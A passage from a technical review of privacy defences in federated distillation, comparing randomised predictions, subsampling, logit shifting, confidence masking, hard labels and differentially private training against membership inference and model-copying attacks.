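3. The client runs the trained model on the $K$ inputs and keeps only the top class for each, written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others.
4. For each input, the client keeps this vector with probability $\beta$. Otherwise it replaces the vector with that of a class drawn uniformly at random.
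5. The server averages the reports for each input, removes the bias, and adds the result to a buffer that holds results from recent rounds. It then trains its model on the buffer.
6. The server trains the model further on public inputs that the model already classifies confidently, using the model's own predictions as labels.

The random class in step 4 can happen to be the true one. The chance of reporting the true label is therefore $\beta + (1-\beta)/C$, and each other label has a chance of $(1-\beta)/C$. The $K$ predictions share the budget equally, so the ratio of these two chances has to be $e^{\varepsilon/K}$, which gives

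$$\beta = \frac{e^{\varepsilon/K}-1}{e^{\varepsilon/K}-1+C}$$

This is the same randomised response as before, described differently. With a total budget of 2, two inputs and ten classes, each prediction gets a budget of 1, and the client again reports the true label 23.2% of the time. With a total budget of 5, the client reports the true label 94.3% of the time for one input, 57.5% for two and 15.5% for ten.

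To choose the next inputs, the server measures how uncertain its model is about each public input, using the entropy of the confidence vector, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The server is more likely to select inputs with higher entropy, since their labels should teach the model more. This choice is also post-processing, as are step 6 and the repeated use of the buffer, so none of them uses any of the privacy budget.

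The buffer makes up for the small number of inputs by letting the server train on the results of many rounds instead of only the latest few labels. It probably also reduces the noise, because the errors on different inputs are independent and a model trained on many inputs can average some of them out. When Qi and colleagues removed the components one at a time, removing the buffer did the most damage.

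They tested PrivateKT on three tasks: recognising MNIST digits, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They set aside 20% of each training set as the public inputs. In some experiments, clients had similar data, and in others they had uneven classes, uneven amounts of data or both. The baselines were FedAvg, two related methods that share model updates, and FedMD and FedED, which share predictions.

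Without privacy protection, all the methods came close to a model trained on pooled data. With a privacy budget of 5, FedAvg's accuracy on MNIST fell by 87%, to little better than guessing. FedMD's score on the X-rays fell by 42% when clients had uneven classes. PrivateKT closed up to 84% of the gap between the existing methods and pooled training, and in its best case came within 1% of the pooled model. It still reached about 94% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 2. Clients needed to report on as few as two inputs per round.

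These results are strong evidence that reducing the upload matters. The baselines were bound to do badly because they had to spread the same budget over thousands of values or more. The public inputs also came from the same source as the private data, which makes the exchange easier than it would be with unrelated images. Qi and colleagues note that the loss relative to pooled training grows on larger datasets, and they don't promise that PrivateKT will beat other methods there. They report that the main conclusions also held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

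The main article doesn't report how many clients took part, although the method depends heavily on that number. With 100 clients and a privacy budget of 1 per prediction, each estimated class share has an error of 0.19. A large buffer can offset some of this error, but a federation of ten hospitals is unlikely to match the MNIST figures at the same budget.

The main article also reports no membership inference attack, so its case for privacy rests on the guarantee alone. A privacy budget of 5 gives a weak guarantee. Suppose a client reports on two inputs, and whether it trained on a particular record determines both top classes. The best possible attack on one round would then find about 43% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 6% at a budget of 2. Real attacks would do much worse, because one record rarely changes even one top class. But at a budget of 5, a client's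 privacy depends largely on that fact, and less on the randomisation.

These figures cover a single round, and budgets normally add up over rounds. Qi and colleagues say the same budget can cover the whole training process if the clients shuffle their messages. In the shuffle model, as Fu and colleagues explain, a trusted intermediary mixes the messages before they reach the server, so the server can't tell who sent each one. Clients that don't trust the server therefore have to trust the intermediary.

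### Randomised labels with five clients

Few other systems randomise predictions. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists four that protect predictions with local differential privacy: PrivateKT, FedPDD, a method that needs only one exchange, and Sun and Lyu's FedMD variant. FedPDD's server averages the noisy predictions and returns them to the clients. Sun and Lyu's variant relies on sampling the private records and adds no noise.

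A more recent method, published at a 2025 conference, appears to avoid the need for many clients. In FedCT, which Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2023) propose in *Little is Enough*, clients share hard labels on the public inputs. The server takes a majority vote for each input, and the clients add the inputs with these labels to their own training data. The randomised version, DP-FedCT, represents each client's labels as a table of zeros and ones, with one row per input and one column per class, and flips entries at random.

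The comparison used five clients with evenly distributed data. The attack score is the area under the ROC curve for membership inference, where 0.5 means random guessing. Both randomised methods had a stated privacy budget of 0.1.

| Method | What clients send | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack score | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Weights | 77% | 0.73 | 83% | 0.72 |
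| DP-FedAvg | Noisy weights | 68% | 0.70 | 69% | 0.71 |
| Distributed distillation | Confidence vectors | 70% | 0.61 | 82% | 0.60 |
| FedCT | Hard labels | 77% | 0.52 | 84% | 0.51 |
| DP-FedCT | Randomised hard labels | 76% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.52 |

Taken at face value, DP-FedCT offers a very strong privacy guarantee with five clients and loses at most four points of accuracy on these two datasets. It loses two to five points on the other three. Abourayya and colleagues attribute these small losses to the majority vote, because the randomisation has to change several clients' labels before it changes the outcome.

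But the budget depends on how many labels one training record can affect, and a true guarantee needs the largest possible number. Abourayya and colleagues estimated it instead, by replacing a record in one client's data 100 times and counting the changes in the client's predictions. The largest count was about 3,000. They acknowledge that the worst case is higher and put it at 50,000, the number of public inputs, which raises the budget from 0.1 to 5/3. Even that seems too low, because they define the count as the number of table entries that change, and a changed label alters two entries, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The worst case is then 100,000 entries and a budget of 10/3. These figures apply to a single upload, but the clients upload new labels repeatedly.

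The 80% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is also hard to reconcile with the stated noise. Dividing a budget of 0.1 by 3,000 entries leaves about 0.00003 for each, so the client has to flip each entry with a probability of almost exactly one half. The resulting table is almost random, and five such tables can't produce a meaningful vote. Much of the accuracy may instead come from the roughly 2,000 labelled images each client had of its own. If not, the experiment used less noise than the budget requires.

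The table gives another reason to doubt the budgets. If a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ covered each training record over the whole run, no attack could score above about 0.525. The attack on DP-FedAvg scored 0.70 on CIFAR-10, so DP-FedAvg's stated budget can't be a guarantee of that kind.

There is better evidence that hard labels leaked little even without randomisation, with attack scores of 0.51 to 0.53 on all five datasets. These scores are averages, which Abourayya and colleagues say may understate the risk to the most vulnerable records.

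### Counts are easier to randomise than predictions

*CRAD* (2026) shows that noise can harm accuracy less when clients share totals. Its clients exchange the number of records they hold in each class to help them judge how far to trust one another's predictions. Adding or removing one record changes one count by 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. The counts stay the same throughout training, so each client needs to release them only once. At a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, protecting all the counts reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.22% to 47.01%. The system does not need a large population of clients.

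However, with a noise scale of 1, a clinic with 900 hepatitis C patients would report 900 give or take one or two, revealing its class mix. Hiding the mix would require enough noise to cover a change in the client's entire dataset, as randomised response on predictions does. *CRAD* also leaves the other information its clients exchange unprotected.

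## The view that lighter perturbation is enough

Randomising every prediction requires either a large population of clients or a very short list of public inputs. Some researchers have therefore looked for protection that changes the predictions less, or leaves them unchanged.

Sun and Lyu calculated how much noise one alternative, FedMD-LDP, would need. It adds Gaussian noise to every prediction in FedMD. Over 20 rounds with 5,000 public inputs each, a client answers 100,000 queries about its model, and each answer uses some of its privacy budget. To stay within their target budget, the noise needs a standard deviation between 10⁴ and 10⁷. They left the method out of their accuracy tables because its results were close to random guessing.

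Their privacy target was unusually strict. They matched the noise to the guarantee of their own method, which with ten clients meant a budget of about 0.001 on handwritten letters and 0.01 on photographs. But FedMD-LDP would need too much noise even with a looser target. With a total budget of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, the noise for 100,000 predictions would have a standard deviation of about 1,700.

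### Training on a random subsample

Sun and Lyu's method, FedMD-NFDP, uses noise-free differential privacy (NFDP). Before training, each client draws $k$ of its $n$ private records at random and never uses the others. It then takes part in FedMD as usual and uploads exact predictions. The only randomness is in the draw, which leaves an attacker unsure whether the client used a particular person's record.

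They proved that drawing without replacement satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{n+1}{n+1-k}, \qquad \delta = \frac{k}{n}$$

If the client draws with replacement, so that it can pick the same record more than once, the values are

$$\varepsilon = k\ln\frac{n+1}{n}, \qquad \delta = 1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k$$

Everything the client does afterwards depends only on the records it drew, so it counts as post-processing. The guarantee therefore stays the same however many rounds are run, which is the method's main attraction.

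In the experiments, ten clients drew their data with replacement. Each client held either 2,880 handwritten letters from FEMNIST, with MNIST digits as the public inputs, or 300 photographs from six classes of CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the public inputs.

| Private data | Records drawn | ε | δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 16 | 0.006 | 0.0062 | 80.64% |
| FEMNIST | 60 | 0.02 | 0.0206 | 88.06% |
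| FEMNIST | 300 | 0.10 | 0.0989 | 93.56% |
| FEMNIST | 2,880 | 1.00 | 0.6321 | 96.63% |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 16 | 0.05 | 0.0583 | 74.40% |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 60 | 0.20 | 0.1815 | 81.58% |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 120 | 0.40 | 0.3301 | 83.57% |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 300 | 1.00 | 0.6327 | 87.38% |

The ε values in the table follow from the theorem. Sun and Lyu report values about 2.3 times smaller, which match their formula only if the logarithm is base 10. Their ε and δ for 16 records also fit 18 draws better than 16. Neither error makes much difference.

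Without any protection, FedMD reached 96.15% accuracy on the letters and 86.88% on the photographs. Compared with that, a client that used only 60 of its 2,880 letters lost about eight points, with an ε that looks excellent. Pretraining partly explains this result, because all clients started from the same model, already trained on labelled data from a similar domain.

### What δ means here

In most uses of differential privacy, δ is a tiny allowance for rare failures, but in FedMD-NFDP it is the probability that the client draws a given record. The theorem does not protect a record once the client has drawn it.

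The proof treats the drawn records themselves as the output and shows that they satisfy the guarantee, so the model and its predictions satisfy it too. A clinic that published 60 complete patient files, picked at random from 2,880, would therefore have the same ε and δ as a clinic that used those 60 files in FedMD-NFDP.

FedMD-NFDP can't meet the usual requirement, restated in *Smoothed Differential Privacy* (2021), that δ shrink faster than $1/n$, because drawing even a single record gives a δ of exactly $1/n$. *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging* (Liu, 2020) derives the same formulas for bagging, in which many models train on random subsamples and vote, and proves that the formulas are tight if one assumes nothing about how the models learn. A better guarantee therefore has to come from the training procedure.

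The theorem also limits an attack with a 1% false positive rate to finding at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 1\% + \delta$ of a client's records. For the letters, that is about 3% with 60 draws, 11% with 300 and 66% with 2,880. Against clients with no protection, distillation-based LiRA found 36% of members on CIFAR-10. The guarantee in the last row for each dataset is therefore too weak to be useful. In those rows, the client has trained on about 63% of its records and left out the rest by chance.

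The 3% limit is an average over people whose risks differ greatly. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person's record is in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a large dataset, any attack on this defence barely beats guessing, yet that one person has no privacy. FedMD-NFDP chooses whom to expose at random, which is fairer, but after the draw the same 60 patients are exposed in every round and the other 2,820 in none. Drawing again in each round would spread the risk more widely, but a given patient would have a 34% chance of being among the 60 at least once in 20 rounds.

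The patients in the draw may also be easier to identify than if the model had been trained on everyone. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that every membership attack they tried weakened as the training set grew, because the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. A model that trains repeatedly on 60 records could easily memorise them. Sun and Lyu ran no membership inference attack, so the size of this effect is unknown.

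The 2,820 patients outside the draw, however, are completely protected from membership inference, because their records never influenced the model. If a public model is good enough that 60 local records suffice, using only 60 is sensible. A small draw protects the clinic as a whole less, because a random draw has roughly the same mix of diagnoses as the full dataset. If half the patients have a diagnosis, its share among 60 drawn records would typically differ from 50% by about six percentage points. Sun and Lyu acknowledge that the method needs clients with plenty of data. It also does worse on uneven data. With a small draw, accuracy on the photographs fell from 75.12% to 53.18% when each client held only one narrow type of image per category.

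Random sampling is better established as an addition to noise. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) explains that a differentially private algorithm needs less noise to give the same protection when it runs on a random sample of the data. The noise still protects the records in the sample.

### Shifting one class

Wan and colleagues kept the perturbation but tried to make a small amount of it do more damage to the attacker. They had a specific attacker in mind, a server that trains a copy of the client's model on its logits, as in their own attack, AdaMSA. Their defence, FedLP, works as follows in each round:

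1. The client trains on its private records and calculates its logits for all the public inputs.
2. It draws a single random number $Z$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. It takes each class in turn, adds $Z$ to that class's logit on every public input, and measures how much this would change the gradients that the server uses to train its copy. The client can't see the copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in.
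4. It picks the class with the largest total change and uploads the logits with that class shifted.

For public input $i$, the client uploads $p'_i = p_i + Z e_{j^*}$, where $e_{j^*}$ has a 1 at the chosen class and 0 elsewhere.

The skin-lesion photograph has logits (6, 3, 1) for mole, melanoma and carcinoma. If the client draws $Z = 1.3$ and melanoma is the chosen class, it uploads (6, 4.3, 1). The confidence vector changes from (0.947, 0.047, 0.006) to (0.841, 0.154, 0.006). The client adds the same 1.3 to the melanoma logit of every other public photograph.

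Wan and colleagues proved two results about this shift. One concerns Gaussian noise spread over all classes with the same expected total size. For small perturbations, putting the whole change on the chosen class disturbs the copy's gradients at least as much. The other limits the damage to the other clients, who have to learn from the altered predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(p)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(p')\big) \le \frac{1}{4}\lVert p-p'\rVert_2^2$$

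The expected divergence is therefore at most $\sigma^2/4$. In the example, the bound is 0.42 and the actual divergence is 0.06. The bound keeps the shared predictions close enough to the true ones to be useful, but it does not limit what the server can learn, and FedLP has no differential privacy guarantee.

The FedLP experiments used ten clients and three image tasks, with privacy loss measured by the accuracy of the server's copy on the client's private test data. One comparison used MNIST as the public inputs and EMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters, as the private data. When each defence limited the copy to 70% accuracy, clients lost about 8% less accuracy with FedLP than with Gaussian or Laplace noise.

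FedLP does have an advantage over ordinary noise, but another of their results casts doubt on the protection itself. The private data in this test were photographs of house numbers, and the public inputs came from CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the client's model reached 71.1% accuracy and the server's copy of it reached 71.3%. When FedLP was strong enough to hold the copy to about 61%, the client's model fell 12.1 points to 59.0%. FedLP had made both models worse, and the copy was still as good as the original.

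Wan and colleagues did not test FedLP against membership inference, and a defence against copying may not protect against it. FedLP adds the same shift to all the client's predictions, so the copies in distillation-based LiRA should learn the shift too, and the attack would be largely unaffected.

### Could the server remove the shift?

FedLP's design creates another weakness, which Wan and colleagues did not examine. This analysis is an inference with no experiment behind it. Independent noise on 5,000 inputs with ten classes leaves the server with 50,000 unknown numbers in each round, while FedLP leaves it with two, the class and the size of the shift.

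A server could estimate both from averages. Suppose a client's average logits over 5,000 public inputs were (2.1, 0.4, −0.3) in one round and (2.2, 1.7, −0.2) in the next. The averages for mole and carcinoma rose by 0.1, and the average for melanoma rose by 1.3. One round of ordinary training would rarely move one class so much more than the others, so the server could conclude that the client had shifted melanoma by about 1.2 more than in the previous round. Using different public inputs each round would hardly change the estimate, because if logits vary across inputs with a standard deviation of 3, an average over 5,000 of them is off by only about 0.04.

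The server can't determine from one comparison which of the two rounds contained the shift. But the client draws a new $Z$ with mean zero every round, so the shifts largely cancel over many rounds and leave the client's usual average for each class. The server can subtract this average from any single round to estimate that round's shift. When clients hold similar data, it can also compare them within the same round. These methods also work when clients send confidence vectors, because the shift reappears in the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' confidences.

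The client's model changes as it learns, and some of that change will look like a shift, which limits how small a shift the server can detect. This doesn't help the client much, because a shift small enough to hide in ordinary training also does little to degrade the server's copy. Drawing a separate $Z$ for every public input would prevent the estimate, but the noise would tend to average out when the server trains its copy, as ordinary noise does. An experiment could easily settle this, since the server only has to correct the logits before running the attack that Wan and colleagues used.

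### Rounding and noisy ensembles

Gong, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, combine several mild measures in a system called FedKD. Clients train to completion on their own and then predict once on each public input, which comes from an unrelated source and has no labels. They round each logit to one of 200 levels. The server weights the clients by how many records of each class they hold, adds up the rounded logits and trains its own model on the result. With $Q$ for the rounding, $\omega_k^c$ for client $k$'s weight on class $c$ and a privacy parameter $\gamma$, the combined logit is

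$$\hat{z}^c = \sum_k \omega_k^c\, Q(z_k^c) + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

With 20 clients and moderate label skew on CIFAR-10, this reached 80.98% accuracy, compared with 78.57% for FedAvg and 80.37% for FedMD. It used about 80 times less communication than FedMD. Under strong skew, its accuracy was 65.46%, lower than both.

The single upload is probably the most valuable of these measures, since it gives the server no sequence of rounds to compare. The noise is less convincing. The formula adds it after the sum, so a server that does the summing has already seen each client's rounded logits without noise. The noise could still protect clients from whoever receives the finished model. Gong and colleagues don't report an ε, but a rough calculation suggests it would be enormous. Suppose the 20 clients have equal weights and logits between −10 and 10. Replacing one client's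 logits could then move each class's average by up to 1, or 10 in total over ten classes. With their default noise scale of 1, ε would be 10 for one public input and 500,000 for all 50,000.

Rounding to 200 levels changes very little. With logits between −10 and 10, each level is 0.1 wide. In the earlier LiRA example, where the patient's confidence stood out by 2.48 standard deviations, rounding could move it by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on the rounding, and an attacker's success probably doesn't depend much on it either.

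Much coarser rounding doesn't stop membership inference either. In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) trained an attack on confidences rounded to one decimal place. It was right 72.9% of the time on records of places people had visited, against 73.0% with exact confidences. The figures were 69.2% and 68.9% on hospital records, and 63.0% and 62.9% on images of tissue samples. The same rounding had defeated equation solving in vertical federated learning because that attack depends on exact values, while membership inference only needs to tell high confidence from low.

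### MemGuard and confidence masking

In MemGuard, Jia and colleagues' own defence, the defender trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by their confidence vectors, as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each prediction, it then looks for a small change to the vector that brings this classifier's output to 0.5, where it can't decide between the two. The change must keep the top class the same and leave a valid set of probabilities. To limit the average distortion, the defender applies the change only with a certain probability. It fixes that random choice for each input, because otherwise an attacker could repeat a query and work out which answer was unaltered.

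The distortion is the sum of the absolute changes to the confidences, and it can be at most 2. On the location records, an average distortion of about 0.8 reduced every attack tested to the accuracy of random guessing. The predicted labels never changed, so the classifier lost no accuracy.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this strategy confidence masking, which hides the evidence of membership in the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. They attacked MemGuard with methods that use only the labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which was the same for the label-only attack with and without MemGuard.

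| Dataset | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (Texas) | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 73.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 67.1% |
| Location records | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 72.1% |
| Adults' incomes (Adult) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The gap attack is the simplest possible one. It labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. Its accuracy is

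$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a check on defences. If an attack on confidences does worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably only disrupted that attack, as in all four rows of the table.

An attacker can still use the confidences. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a retest of MemGuard in which the attacker knew about the defence, applied it to its own shadow models and set its thresholds accordingly. The attack was 69.1% accurate on the location records and 74.2% on the hospital records, compared with 50.1% and 50.3% for the strongest attack that Jia and colleagues had used. On the hospital records, the attacker reached 74.2% just by checking whether the model's prediction was correct. Without MemGuard, the best attacks scored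 81.1% on the location records and 79.4% on the hospital records. MemGuard therefore removed most of what the confidences add to the labels, but the labels alone already reveal a good deal.

MemGuard was designed for a company that answers customers' queries with a finished model. In federated distillation, the server sees predictions from many successive versions of a model, and other clients train on them, so distortion can harm their training, which wasn't a concern for the company. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *United We Defend* that defences that clients apply separately are ineffective against attacks that follow a record through successive rounds. They studied shared weights, but the server in federated distillation can also follow a record if it can repeatedly include that record among the public inputs.

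### Hard labels

If confidences can't be masked safely, clients can send hard labels instead. In Sun and Lyu's experiments with ten clients, hard labels gave slightly higher accuracy than logits, with 81.58% against 80.74% on the letters and 75.12% against 74.55% on the photographs. Hard labels also make it impossible to calculate LiRA's usual score, which needs the client's confidence in the target record.

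The remaining leakage depends on the gap between training and test accuracy. A client in the experiments by Shi and colleagues reached 54.6% accuracy on test images when training alone. If it classified all its training images correctly, the gap attack, which labels a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, would be right 72.7% of the time from one label per record. But it would also mislabel 54.6% of non-members. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, fewer than 2% of the records it flagged would belong to members, so one hard label gives almost no certainty about an individual.

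To do better, label-only attacks query variations on the record. They rest on the observation that models hold on to their answers more firmly for records they trained on. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) confirmed that members lie further from the boundary at which the predicted class changes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured this in three ways:

- **Shifted or rotated copies.** The attacker checks how many slightly altered versions of an image keep the right label. This takes only a handful of queries.
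- **Random noise.** The attacker adds random noise many times and counts the right labels. With fewer than 300 queries, this was the best of the three.
- **Distance to the boundary.** The attacker searches step by step for the smallest change that alters the label. With about 2,500 queries per record, it matched the best attack on confidences.

On CIFAR-100, the boundary search was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack on the full confidence vector. The attack using shifted copies reached 84.6%, only a point above the gap attack. It worked much better on models trained on shifted images, because these models also learn to recognise the altered versions of their training images.

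In federated distillation, the server can run these attacks directly only if it can add its own inputs to the public set. In a system like FedMD, it would then have 5,000 queries per round, enough to test about 16 records with 300 noisy copies each. The search for the boundary is poorly suited to this setting because each query depends on the previous answer. The server gets answers only once per round, and by then the client's model has changed. A client might also notice a public set with hundreds of near-identical images.

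An attack that needs only one query per record may be possible, although Shi and colleagues did not test it. Suppose that ten clients send hard labels for an unusual record and only the target client's label is correct. Models tend to classify such records correctly only if they trained on them, so the target's correct label is evidence of membership. This attack would be a simpler version of co-op LiRA that compares only the clients' labels, and it would work best on the unusual records that are most at risk.

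The case for hard labels is strongest when the attacker needs to be nearly certain. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a label-only attack with a single query, notes that earlier label-only attacks needed many queries and found few members at low false positive rates. Nearly all the high success rates for label-only attacks are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also point out that the models they attacked had small training sets and overfit badly.

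Hard labels are therefore a better light defence than rounding or masking, because they discard the scores and don't rely on the attacker misreading them. They still expose the client's class mix, since a model trained mostly on cats will often answer "cat". How well they protect membership depends on how the model was trained. In the comparison by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, consistently reduced membership leakage. Both lowered test accuracy, although starting from a model pretrained on other data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

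## The view that privacy belongs in training or in the aggregate

Differentially private training reduces membership leakage more consistently than most other defences, and some researchers want clients to train the model this way without adding noise to its predictions. If the training is differentially private, the model's outputs are post-processing, so the client can share predictions on any number of public inputs without further privacy loss. Other researchers accept that each client's model leaks and add noise only to the combined vote of all clients. One person's record is usually held by one client and can change only that client's vote, so the noise can be small compared with the total when hundreds of clients vote.

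### Training the model privately

The usual method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, the clipping bound $G$, so that no single record can push the weights very far. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum. With $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$ and $B$ for the batch size, the step uses

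$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / G)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 G^2 I)\right)$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps together determine the privacy budget. Each step uses some of the budget, so the total used grows with every round of training. It does not grow with the number of public inputs, which is the advantage over randomising predictions.

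Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on DS-FL with CIFAR-10, using ten clients with nearly even class distributions and a clipping bound of 10. In the second round, they ran their label distribution attack and co-op LiRA, which compares a client's confidence with that of the other clients.

| Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy | Members found at 1% FPR | KL divergence, label distribution attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
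| 0 | ∞ | 59.09% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | above 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | above 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | above 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

The smallest amount of noise removed most of the membership leak and lowered accuracy by about ten points. With a noise multiplier of 1, the attack was barely better than guessing, but the models were only about twice as accurate as guessing.

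Even the smallest amount of noise made the label distribution attack worse than guessing equal shares for every class. The attack's divergence rose only to 0.10, but the classes were so even that this guess would score about 0.05. The test therefore can't show whether DP-SGD hides an uneven mix, which is the case that matters. There is little reason to expect it to, because DP-SGD hides only single records.

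### Why such a weak budget stopped the attack

An ε of 231 provides no useful guarantee. At a 1% false positive rate, any ε above about 4.6 already allows an attack to find nearly all members, since $e^{4.6}$ is about 100. Shi and colleagues reported the results without explaining them, but the gap between the guarantee and the attack has several likely causes.

The privacy budget has to hold against a worst-case attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step, knows every other record and targets the most exposed person. The server in this test saw only the predictions of a model that had finished training for the round, and it had just nine other clients for comparison.

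Noise also harms memorisation more than general learning. A model learns about cats from hundreds of gradients that push in roughly the same direction, but it memorises an odd photograph from that photograph's gradient alone. A little noise can hide that single gradient while preserving much of what the hundreds have in common.

Some of the protection probably comes from the models having learned less, since shorter local training reduces the leak even without noise. A fairer test would compare the noisy model with one trained without noise and stopped at 48.68% accuracy. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop to 2.86% is due to the noise.

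The choice of attack matters too. If all the clients train with noise, their confidences vary more and their models are worse references for co-op LiRA. Distillation-based LiRA doesn't use the other clients and was stronger against DS-FL, but Shi and colleagues did not run it against DP-SGD.

### Why small clients lose so much accuracy

DP-SGD adds noise to each of a ResNet-18's 11 million weights. The noise vector has length of about $\sigma G \sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, $G$ is the clipping bound and $d$ is the number of weights. With a multiplier of 0.1, the noise is as long as the sum of about 330 records' gradients, each at the clipping bound and all pointing the same way. With a multiplier of 1, it is as long as the sum of about 3,300, and each client in the test had about 4,000 records. Training still works to some extent because the noise points in a new direction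 at each step and partly cancels out.

A company with millions of records can use very large batches, which add up more signal against the same noise, but a client with 4,000 records can't. With a batch of ordinary size, each of the client's records appears in a larger share of the steps, so every step uses more of the privacy budget. A lower clipping bound might have preserved more accuracy at the same ε, since the noise shrinks with the bound and ε depends on the noise multiplier, not the bound.

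Larger networks usually improve accuracy but make this problem worse. In *Voting-based Approaches for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2020), Zhu, Yu and colleagues trained image classifiers with noisy gradients at an ε of about 4. Replacing AlexNet, an older and simpler network, with ResNet-50 reduced accuracy from 32.6% to 25.8%. Without privacy protection, the same change raised accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

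### Noise on a small classifier

A client can avoid putting noise on millions of weights if a public model does most of the work. Sattler, Korjakow and colleagues (2021) took a first step in this direction in *FEDAUX*. The server trains a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of useful measurements, on unlabelled public data. Each client then trains a small logistic classifier on these features to tell its own records from a set of public ones. For each remaining public input, this classifier's output $s_i(x)$ shows how closely the input resembles the client's data, and the server uses it to weight the client's prediction $f_i(x)$:

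$$\frac{\sum_i s_i(x)\, f_i(x)}{\sum_i s_i(x)}$$

Without noise, the scores would reveal something about the client's records, so the client adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the small classifier, with an ε of 0.1. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the client can then score any number of inputs without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the scores, since the clients still send the server their main models without noise.

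Hoech, Rischke and colleagues (2022) closed that gap in *FedAUXfdp*. Their clients freeze the public feature extractor and train only a final logistic layer, which has thousands of weights instead of millions. They add noise to this layer as well. Because the training problem has a single best solution, Hoech and colleagues could prove a limit on how far one record can move it. For $C$ classes, a client with $n$ records and a regularisation strength $\lambda$ (a penalty on large weights), the limit is

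$$\frac{2\sqrt{C}}{\lambda n}$$

The noise is proportional to this limit, so it shrinks as the client's data grows. With ten classes, a λ of 0.01, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.00001, a client with 2,500 records adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 to each weight. For a client with 250 records, the standard deviation is about 25.

Twenty clients shared CIFAR-10 and trained in a single round. The scores had a privacy budget of 0.1, and the budget for the final layer varies in the table.

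| ε for the final layer | Accuracy, almost one class per client | Accuracy, nearly even classes |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 1.0 | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 75.2% | 71.7% |
| 0.1 | 60.8% | 34.6% |
| 0.01 | 36.3% | 11.7% |

At a total ε of 0.6, a version of FedAvg with the same pretraining reached 46.0% and 74.1%. FedAUXfdp therefore had an advantage only on uneven data, where weighting by scores helps most. The more general gain comes from pretraining. In the DS-FL test, clients trained from scratch with slightly more data each and reached 21.34% at an ε of 231. However, the pretraining data resembled the private data, since nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. When Hoech and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the public data with another network, accuracy on the most uneven split fell from 77.2% to 70.4%.

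Their proof has a gap that is easy to repair. It assumes that every feature vector has a length of at most one, which clients ensure by dividing all their vectors by the length of the longest one in their own data. The proof doesn't account for the fact that replacing the record that has the longest vector would rescale all the others. Clipping each vector to a fixed maximum length would solve this. The limit is also higher than necessary, because the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights can't be longer than $\sqrt{2}$ for any number of classes. With ten classes, less than half the noise would be enough.

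FedAUXfdp doesn't require clients to trust the server, but it protects only individual records. A model that is still 75% accurate after noise is added has kept most of what it learned about its classes, so its predictions probably still reveal which classes appear in the client's data.

### PATE

The idea of adding noise to a vote comes from Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Their method, PATE, was designed for one organisation that holds all the sensitive records:

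1. The organisation splits the records into separate groups and trains one model, a "teacher", on each.
2. For each public input, every teacher votes for a class.
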